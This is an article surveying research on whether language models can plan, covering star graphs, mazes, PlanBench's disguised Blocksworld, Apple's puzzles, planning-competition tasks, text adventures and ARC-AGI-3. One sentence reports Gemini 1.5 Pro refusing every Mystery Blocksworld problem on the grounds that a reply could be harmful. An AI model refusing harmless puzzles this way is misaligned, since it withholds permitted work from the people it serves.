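The prompt lists the six connections in random order and gives S as the start and F as the goal. The first step is the only hard one, because nothing about A or D shows which leads to F. After D, each point has only one way forward.

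Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024 that networks trained to predict the next token failed this task completely. During training, a network receives the correct path so far when it predicts each point, so it can get every point after the first right by looking up the only available connection. It learns to do this instead of learning to search, and when it solves a new graph on its own, it guesses the first step.

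Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the trick by asking for the first step only. They then measured the longest branches on which a model could do better than guessing, without any written reasoning:

| Model | Branch length |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

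These figures are generous because a model only had to do detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. Looking ahead is also easy in the star, since a model can start from the goal and follow one connection back at a time. In the random networks of the earlier ImplicitHop test, models often failed to name a point just two connections away.

Models struggled with long branches rather than large graphs. They failed on a graph of only 13 points with two branches of six points each, but solved much larger graphs with shorter branches. Without examples, GPT-5.4 could handle branches only one point longer than GPT-4o, although the versions tested were about a year and a half apart. Newer models may do better, but progress on this measure was slow while other abilities improved rapidly.

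The results seem to contradict Saparov's, whose tiny networks learned to look 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Saparov's networks were trained on easy and hard problems together and could build on what they learned from the easy ones, while Xu's models were trained on only one branch length at a time. Models trained only on branches of six, seven or eight points never did better than chance, but some trained on shorter branches could do so at eight, so the models could carry out a longer search than they could discover from right and wrong answers alone.

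The task became easy when a model could write out its reasoning. After 20 training updates on examples of working backwards from the goal in writing, a model solved branches of 20 points, the longest the researchers tried.

Other measurements of unwritten planning also find short horizons. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the internals of Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Some of these models choose "an" over "a" because they have already selected a later word such as "accountant", and this ability grows with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often picked a rhyme in advance but rarely planned far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict a model's upcoming reasoning from its hidden states. The correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two steps. This is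 weaker evidence than the star graphs, because some text is easy to predict even if the model has no plan.

### Writing the map before the route

If models can't look far ahead without writing anything down, what they write matters. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 50,000 mazes described in text. The mazes were at most 10 by 10 squares, and each had exactly one route to the goal. The researchers then tested the models on mazes of up to 20 by 20.

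Some models learned to give the route directly, and others to write it out backwards from the goal first. Neither group could plan full routes in mazes much larger than those it had trained on. A third group learned to write what the researchers call a cognitive map. The model lists the possible moves from the start and where each leads, then does the same for those squares until it reaches the goal, and finally traces the route back. For the six rooms, with dax as the start and fep as the goal, a map of this kind might read:

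```
dax: wug, toma
wug: blick, fep
fep reached from wug, wug reached from dax
plan: dax, wug, fep
```

These models did far better on larger mazes. They were trained on mazes up to difficulty level 15 and solved more than 40% of those at level 25. They also solved more than 20% of problems that took about 1,200 tokens, twice as many as the longest training problems.

The comparison with the second group is the most useful part of the study because those models also wrote a chain of thought. They wrote the route backwards, which is already the answer, so they had to finish the search before writing the first line. The map spreads the search over many lines, each of which requires checking only the neighbouring squares. It also records where the model has been, which helps it avoid going round in circles.

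Kim and colleagues could not get the same behaviour by prompting alone and had to train it. That was before reasoning models were common. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 67.84% on a test of crossing game maps given as text. Nasir et al. (2024) took this as a sign that the task was still hard in *GameTraversalBenchmark*. Current reasoning models write far longer chains of thought, so neither result establishes a limit on what they can do.

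Writing everything down gives the model more chances to make mistakes, since a map of a 20-by-20 maze may need an entry for each of several hundred squares. If the model gets each square right 99% of the time and the only route is 40 moves long, it has about a 67% chance of recording the whole route correctly. Kim's models got gradually worse as the mazes grew, as they would if mistakes accumulated, whereas the models without maps failed abruptly.

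## Planning from written rules when the names give no help

In a maze or a set of rooms, the only kind of action is moving to a neighbouring place. Most environments have several kinds of action, each possible only under certain conditions, and a prompt can list all the actions and their conditions. Researchers test whether a model plans from these rules, rather than from prior knowledge of trucks, lifts or building blocks, by changing the names in the rules and keeping everything else the same.

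### One action under three sets of names

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes an environment in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the actions that change them. The task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and those that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

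The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. This is the action of placing one block on another:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect       (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
                     (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. The hand must hold the first block, and the second must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the first block is on the second, the first is clear, the second is not, and the hand is empty. The other three actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, and taking it off another block. Together, the four actions define every transition without listing any individually. With five blocks, they connect 501 arrangements, not counting those with a block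 in the hand.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned Blocksworld into a test for language models and added disguised versions. One of these, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names with misleading English words. The same action then reads:

```
(:action overcome
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (pain ?x) (province ?y))
  :effect       (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony)
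                     (not (pain ?x)) (not (province ?y))))
```

Another version uses random strings of 16 characters, cut to four here:

```
(:action j4gv
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (a46z ?x) (tv30 ?y))
  :effect       (and (b6e9 ?x ?y) (tv30 ?x) (cql4)
                     (not (a46z ?x)) (not (tv30 ?y))))
```

In a simple Mystery problem, b craves c at the start, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. In plain Blocksworld, the same plan is to take b off c, put b on the table, pick up c, and stack c on b. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any Mystery problems, on the grounds that a reply could be harmful.

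A symbolic planner, a conventional search program, is unaffected by unhelpful names because it uses names only to check whether two of them are the same. It finds the actions whose preconditions match the current facts, adds and deletes facts as the effects require, and keeps searching until all the goal facts are present. If "province" replaces "clear" everywhere, every comparison gives the same result and the planner finds the same plan. Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at a planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowledge of particular domains.

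For a language model, a disguise is a fairly harsh test, because it also removes an ordinary aid to memory.

### GPT-4, o1 and approximate retrieval

The main PlanBench test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take at most 16 steps to solve. The table shows the share of these problems that three models each solved. GPT-4's prompt included one solved example, and the other models' prompts included none.

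| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not given |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

The GPT-4 figures come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group became the best-known source of scepticism about planning by language models. It argued that a model reasoning from the stated rules should still succeed when the names change, because the rules stay the same. GPT-4's success nearly vanished with the new names, so its plans for ordinary blocks probably came from matching patterns in text, which the group later called "approximate retrieval".

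Two follow-up tests supported the argument. In the first, a validator pointed out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans, and GPT-4 could try again up to 15 times. It repaired 41 of 50 failed plans for ordinary problems but only 5 of 50 for Mystery problems. In the second, the prompt explained what every misleading word meant in terms of blocks, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the Mystery problems. The second result is stronger evidence because GPT-4 could have translated each problem, solved it as an ordinary one and translated the answer back.

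Still, the argument relies on too strict a standard for reasoning, because someone can reason from rules and yet make more mistakes when the rules are about provinces and cravings. Of 50 volunteers, 39 found a valid plan for a plain problem, but the researchers did not test any volunteers on the disguised version, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4's 4.3%. A fall to almost nothing is good evidence against GPT-4, but a moderate fall in another model would not show that the model was only retrieving.

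That distinction began to matter with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) described it as a move from approximate retrieval towards approximate reasoning, but remained doubtful about its reliability. It solved 23.6% of 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Given 100 small problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and gave a full plan for 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a standard symbolic planner, solved all 600 test problems in under a third of a second each.

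The group made the random-string version in case the misleading words, public since 2022, were in o1's training data. But they also changed the prompt format, and long random strings are hard for a model to copy, so the fall from 52.8% to 37.3% is only weak evidence of leaked answers. Scores also fell in a second domain, moving packages by truck and plane. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview solved 94% of these problems, and 52% once random strings had replaced the names.

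### Apple's puzzles

A well-known paper from Apple kept the familiar names and made the problems bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row change sides.
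- River Crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat, and nobody may be near another person's partner unless their own partner is there too.
- Blocks World.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written thinking, and gave each up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed from puzzle to puzzle, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

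Critics replied that some answers were too long to write down. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 16,383 for fourteen. At five tokens per move, the fourteen-disk answer needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the token limit allows. The critics are right about puzzles of that size, but the models failed on much smaller ones. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested models with at most eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens, and found that the token limit was not the main cause of failure.

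*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that some of the test's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but a boat of that size can take at most five pairs across. No model could have solved the puzzle with six or more pairs, so those results can't count against the models. The objection doesn't affect the results on the other three puzzles.

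The remaining evidence about world models is weaker than the title suggests. The Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model can follow a known procedure for hundreds of moves without a mistake. It hardly tests whether a model can learn an environment from its context, because the rules fit in three sentences and the solution is in many textbooks. A model that made one mistake per hundred moves would get only about 8% of eight-disk answers right. The models tested were also from early 2025, and later ones have written much longer plans.

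### 360 new tasks

The clearest evidence of progress is Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they updated in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench.

Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The program VAL then checked whether each action's preconditions were met and whether the plan reached the goal. For the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with plain names first and random strings second. The planner's results are the same for both.

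| Domain | Best planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, minding allergies) | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 |
| Miconic (carry passengers in a lift) | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples on a planet) | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to their places) | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 |
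| Spanner (fetch spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 |

The planner is Scorpion Maidu, which solved more tasks than the other two planners in the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with plain names and three fewer with random strings. Two older models lost more from the change. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, dropped from 157 tasks to 93, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, dropped from 20 to none. GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version.

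How the language models compare with the planners depends on the limits set for the planners. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory on one processor core, while the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips, and a longer time limit might put the planner ahead. Gemini's own score doesn't depend on the planners' limits. A model can't pass the validator by guessing when a plan has 200 steps and one impossible action makes it invalid. GPT-5's longest valid plan, for a lift problem, had 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires.

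A simple routine can solve some of these problems. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from scratch. This plan is valid but usually longer than necessary, and the test accepted plans of any length. The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where much the same sequence of actions recurs for each child or nut. They did much worse than the planner in Rovers. Even with a routine, a model has to track the state accurately at every step, such as which block is on which. So the results are good evidence that the models can track state in writing, and weaker evidence that they can search.

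*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested the quality of Gemini 3.0 Pro's plans in Blocksworld and in a disguised version that goes beyond changing names and recasts the blocks as an abstract problem about rewriting a graph. The model's plans were close to the shortest possible in both. The number of tokens it wrote grew in proportion to the number of steps, as one would expect if it was following connections one at a time.

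Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more tokens on disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The limit may therefore explain part of the remaining gap between plain and disguised tasks.

### Seeing through the disguise

A model may still recognise a familiar game under random names and plan from memory. In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified renamed versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, such as a grid with things to push. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

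If the model succeeded because it recognised domains, disguising the names should have hurt its performance only a little in the four it recognised and a lot in the other four. Readers can check this directly in the paper's tables, and the same split is informative for other models.

| Model | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Domains it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
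| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group, which is strong evidence that recognition is not the whole explanation. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from recognition. Its Transport score rose by four tasks under random names, so chance alone can shift a domain's score by several tasks.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost far more in the first group. Those four domains include some of the most famous in planning, and the plain names may have helped the two models recall useful knowledge that they couldn't recall once the names were disguised. Gemini, by contrast, could recover that knowledge from the structure. The four may also just be harder to follow without helpful names, since most involve objects that get in each other's way. Corrêa and colleagues don't report which domains GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised,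 so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

A model that recognises Sokoban can use general advice, such as never pushing a box into a corner, but it still has to work out the answer to a new task, because the positions of the boxes are only in the prompt. A model can also benefit from earlier practice without writing the game's name. All eight domains and many solved tasks from them are public. The study used new tasks with existing rules, so it shows that a strong model can plan without helpful names, but not how well it plans with rules it hasn't seen before.

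Newly written domains can help close this gap. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) adds two new domains to three existing ones. The models read an English description with ordinary names, and their actions were checked against a hidden PDDL file. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could write out a whole plan. But the study had only 50 tasks, and one of its four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and inexpensive, so it can't replace a large test of the strongest models on new rules.

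In a second condition, the models worked as agents that could inspect the state whenever they liked, and an impossible action ended the attempt. No agent solved more than 40% of the problems, even though acting shouldn't be harder than planning. An agent can read the description, make the whole plan and then carry it out. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failures came from trying an impossible action.

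### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings remove the help that names give, and misleading names can also do harm. Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading names picked by hand. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to find more harmful ones. It proposed a set of names, a stronger model tried to plan with them, and the small model received a reward whenever the plan failed. A symbolic solver confirmed that the renamed tasks still had solutions.

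The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 succeeded when it had to write a plan in one go. The first two tasks take place in a simple grid world.

| Task | Plain names | Random English words | Trained names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |

The names also lowered the success rate of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model not used in the training, though less consistently. In Blocksworld, its success rate fell to 40%, only slightly below the 44% it reached with random words.

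Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each name really meant. It recovered most of the meanings, and when they rewrote the tasks using its guesses, it planned well again. This failure differs from GPT-4's, which persisted even when the prompt supplied the translation. DeepSeek-R1 could work out the vocabulary and could plan, but often failed to do both at once. In the object task, it normally used about 61 words of self-correction, such as "wait", per attempt, but only about four when it failed with the trained names. Telling it to translate first might prevent many of these failures, and so might feedback. With up to three attempts and a validator's comments in between, its success in Blocksworld with the trained names rose from 33% to 76%.

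These results show that the scores with random strings on the 360 tasks are not a worst case, because other names could push them lower. How much lower is unknown for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the attacks targeted models from 2025. Ordinary private software is unlikely to contain names optimised to cause failure, although an attacker could put them there.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) isolated the effect of names more cleanly in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They replaced a growing share of the names in 40 small Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones, so they could compare versions of the same task.

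| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The length of the shortest plan was the same throughout, so the drop must come from the names. A standard formula from symbolic planning, which estimates difficulty as if actions never undid anything, tracked the length of the shortest plan very closely but does not account for this effect. The study provides little evidence about strong models because it tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without long reasoning, and capped its output at 2,048 tokens.

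### What can happen next and what can ever happen

A language model that finds plans well may still be weak at other uses of a world model. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed models' answers to 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning domains with ordinary names. They looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would explain which questions each model got right, and two fitted best.

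The first, operational reasoning, covers which actions are possible now and what they would change. In the six rooms, it would answer "which doors lead out of wug?" The second, structural enumeration, covers what can happen at any point in the future. It would answer "can the traveller still reach fep if both its doors are locked?" or "which room must every route to blick pass through?" (The answers are no and wug.) In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a right answer is a product:

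```
P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)
```

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's demands on each, and σ turns the difference between each ability and its demand into a probability. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting the first demand and a 20% chance of meeting the second, it answers correctly 18% of the time.

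Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability and barely changed the second. To find out why, Huang and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.5-27B, a complete list of what was reachable. Its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, but its score on questions about which actions could ever become possible rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, its score on reachable facts fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the environment wrongly.

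All the models in this study had 27 billion parameters or fewer, so the pattern may not hold for the largest ones. The pattern doesn't contradict the results on the 360 tasks, because a planner needs only one route to the goal and can often find one without considering everything that might happen. Proving that no route exists requires some grasp of every reachable state, which is consistent with the failures on impossible goals. o1-preview recognised about a quarter of them in 2024. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues two years later, models recognised fewer than one in ten, though the tasks were different and the models varied in strength. Corrêa and colleagues scored models only on the plans they found, so their benchmark can't reveal this weakness.

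### Rules that contradict familiar ones

A test can also keep the familiar names and change a rule, instead of disguising the names, so that relying on memory leads the model to errors. In 2024, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues published a set of such "counterfactual" tasks. They asked models to add numbers in base 9, to work with a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings on a board with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions.

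Separate questions showed that the models often understood the changed rule but still didn't apply it reliably, much as a person who understands base 9 may still carry at ten out of habit. So the drop measures how much the models' skill depended on practice with the usual rules, but it doesn't show that they had no general method.

o1-preview made a similar kind of mistake with impossible goals. In PDDL, "on a c" means that block a rests directly on block c. In one answer, Valmeekam and colleagues report, the model argued that this goal was met because a was on b and b was on c, so a was somewhere above c. That is a reasonable use of the English word "on" and a wrong use of the stated definition. In another answer, it counted a goal as achieved because it had been true partway through the plan. The prompt contained the full PDDL rules, which leave no room for either reading.

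*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) adds constraints, written in English, to Blocksworld and other standard domains, and encodes each one in new PDDL files so that a program can check the result. It also includes versions with disguised names. An added constraint is easier to handle than a reversed rule because a model can often adjust the usual plan. CL-bench's fictional legal systems depart further from familiar rules, but the benchmark doesn't pair each invented rule with its ordinary counterpart, so it can't measure how much a model's knowledge of the ordinary rules interferes.

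A sharper test would reverse a rule in a domain that a model is known to recognise even under random names. In Sokoban, for example, the player can only push boxes, so a researcher could disguise a version in which the player can only pull them. Any ordinary solution run backwards solves a pulling task, so the two versions are easy to match for solution length. A model that recognised the game and relied on memory would try to push a box, and the validator would reject its plan at that step.

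## Learning an unknown game by playing it

A model given the rules of Sokoban in its prompt can start planning immediately. When a game comes without rules, the model first has to find out what its actions do, and possibly what counts as winning, and each attempt uses up a move. It has to choose some actions to gain information, infer rules from the results, and drop a rule when later results contradict it.

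Suppose the door between wug and fep is locked, and a traveller in wug rings a bell. The door opens. The bell may open that door from anywhere, or it may open every locked door of the room where it rings. Once the door has locked itself again, the traveller can test this by ringing the bell in blick and coming back to check the door, because only the first rule predicts that it will be open. Ringing again in wug wouldn't help, since both rules predict that the door will open. A traveller who just wants to reach fep has no reason to go to blick, but without that test may not know later whether the bell will open a locked door in zib. The symbolic planners of the previous section would never make the trip, because their rules are complete from the start and they have nothing to gain from an experiment.

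### Text games with published solutions

Text adventures describe a place in prose and accept typed commands such as "go north". Players often draw a map as they go, which makes these games a natural test for language models. *MANGO* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tests map-making separately from play. It gives the model walkthroughs of 53 mazes from text adventures, each a list of moves that visit every location but don't use every path. The model then answers hundreds of questions about where a series of moves ends or how to get from one place to another, such as from West of House to the Attic in *Zork*. GPT-4, the best model tested, still did poorly on these questions, which people find easy.

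*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models by having them play 25 adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Some of the games take a person more than 30 hours. The model gets up to 500 moves and keeps the whole transcript, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. In one version it can also read the official hints. The paper describes models that went round in circles or wrongly remembered picking up objects. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse their route up. The six-room record in the first section required the same inference, since its shortest route appeared only in reverse.

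Successes in these games are hard to interpret because fans have been publishing maps and full solutions for decades. A model that finds the Attic may have worked out the route from the transcript or remembered it from training. The hints have the same problem, since they are also online. Failures are more informative. The models on the cliff had the route in their context, and quite possibly in their weights, but didn't use it.

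One remedy is to rename the rooms and connect them differently, so that a remembered route leads to the wrong place. Another is to use games that came out after the model's training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, finished *Pokémon FireRed*, which players have documented exhaustively. The model also won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its knowledge cutoff. The *Slay the Spire 2* result is better evidence of learning from context, though the sequel shares a good deal with the original game.

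### Guessing at unseen rooms

Games that a program generates have no walkthroughs. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated 100 nine-room floor plans for Coin Collector, a text game in which the player can only move and take a coin. The game is partially observable, meaning that the player sees only part of its state. The model knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but it discovers the connections between rooms only by moving.

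The study compared two ways of planning. A conservative planner relies only on connections it has seen, so it plans as far as an unexplored room, looks around and plans again. An aggressive planner guesses all the missing connections, plans the whole route to the coin, and replans when the game rejects a move. Three recent models reached the coin about equally often with either planner. The aggressive planners had nothing to base their guesses on, so they made far more failed attempts and saved only a few calls to the model.

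In another condition, the prompt included accurate statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the floor plans. Aggressive planning then took about 40% fewer calls than conservative planning, but it still failed more often. A route that depends on three independent guesses, each right 86% of the time, works only 64% of the time.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat such statistics almost as facts. The evidence comes from a version in which the model wrote its assumptions in PDDL for a symbolic planner. But ordinary PDDL can't express "86%", and the method required the model to fill every gap, so it had to write each guess as if it were certain. The models did rely more on the higher percentages. Since every statistic was true, the experiment also can't show how quickly a model stops relying on a false one.

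The most sensible strategy may be to use the statistics only to decide which door to try first, but the study left this out. The closest strategy it included was a hybrid that started with bold guesses and became conservative after a certain number of failures. As a planner, the hybrid reduced failed attempts while making nearly as few calls as the aggressive version.

A second game, based on the ALFWorld household tasks, included no statistics but had five rooms with realistic contents. A model could use what it knew about homes to guess where to look for an object. Aggressive planning again took fewer calls and failed more often, so general knowledge in the weights can reduce the exploration needed when the environment is typical.

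### 135 games without instructions

A player of Coin Collector at least knows what moving does and what the coin is for, but a model playing ARC-AGI-3 isn't told the rules, the controls or what winning would look like. Designers at a studio set up by the ARC Prize Foundation made its 135 small games by hand. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the whole prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise covers only the form of the reply.

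On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue a goal. To check that two games differed enough, the developers asked whether a single program at most half as long as two separate solutions could solve both.

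Each game has a series of levels. The first works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned in new layouts, so repeating the moves that won an earlier level doesn't help. The developers also ran players that chose moves at random. They generally allowed these players at most one success in 10,000 attempts, but accepted a higher rate on the tutorials. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

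Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private: outside models play them through the model developers' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have different mechanics by design.

### Ten people per game

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The statement "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is true of the testers as a group, but the typical tester did not finish everything. OpenAI applied the benchmark's own formula to the public game logs and estimated that the average tester scored 48%.

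The formula rewards economy. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the baseline. The model's score for that level is then:

```
level score = min(1.15, baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²
```

A model that finishes a level in as many actions as the human baseline scores 100% on that level. One that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The software stops the model when it reaches five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that finishes the first two at human pace and then gets stuck scores 20%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

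The baseline has biases in both directions. It excludes everyone who failed the level, so on hard levels it includes mainly the stronger players. But the testers received $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to think for long before each move.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the highest-scoring language model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model could score about half a percent by finishing only the tutorial levels of about four of the 55 games.

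Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is striking because the same model rivals a leading symbolic planner when it can read the rules, which these games didn't provide. In a 2025 trial competition, a much simpler system did better, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried those. The games were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the language models learned little from their moves.

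### Three ways to misread a game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three recurring kinds of failure in 160 replays of the next two leading models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key pour the paint. It never connected these observations, and it scored zero. In the terms defined at the start, it had learned individual transitions but had not found the goal it needed to plan with them.

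The second failure was mistaking the game for a famous one. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combining keys, for *Breakout*, and spent its moves testing ideas that only made sense in *Breakout*. Other replays contain references to *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and Sokoban. In the renamed planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro could correctly recognise Sokoban without hurting its performance. But here the designers had avoided existing games, so a resemblance was nearly always misleading.

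The third failure was to win a level with a false theory of how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough to be won despite this mistake, so winning didn't reveal it. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but the model kept its theory about clicks, decided that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. Testing the theory between the levels would have taken a few moves.

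ARC Prize adds that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory early and acted on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, which involves mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but still considered whether the game was *Frogger* or Tower of Hanoi.

This difference may not come entirely from the models. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not available from the scored runs, so ARC Prize obtained it from separate runs in which the model was asked to explain itself. OpenAI also later found that the benchmark's software had been discarding the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after every move. A model that has to interpret the game afresh each turn will naturally keep reconsidering what kind of game it is.

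### What the software lets a model remember

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its context between actions. ARC Prize kept its harness plain so that every company's model would play under the same conditions. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026, OpenAI looked into what information the model received.

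The model had its past moves and the brief notes with them, but not the plans or inferences behind those moves. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the text could hold at most 42 screens. In a game that takes a few hundred moves, the harness would have deleted the early experiments well before the end.

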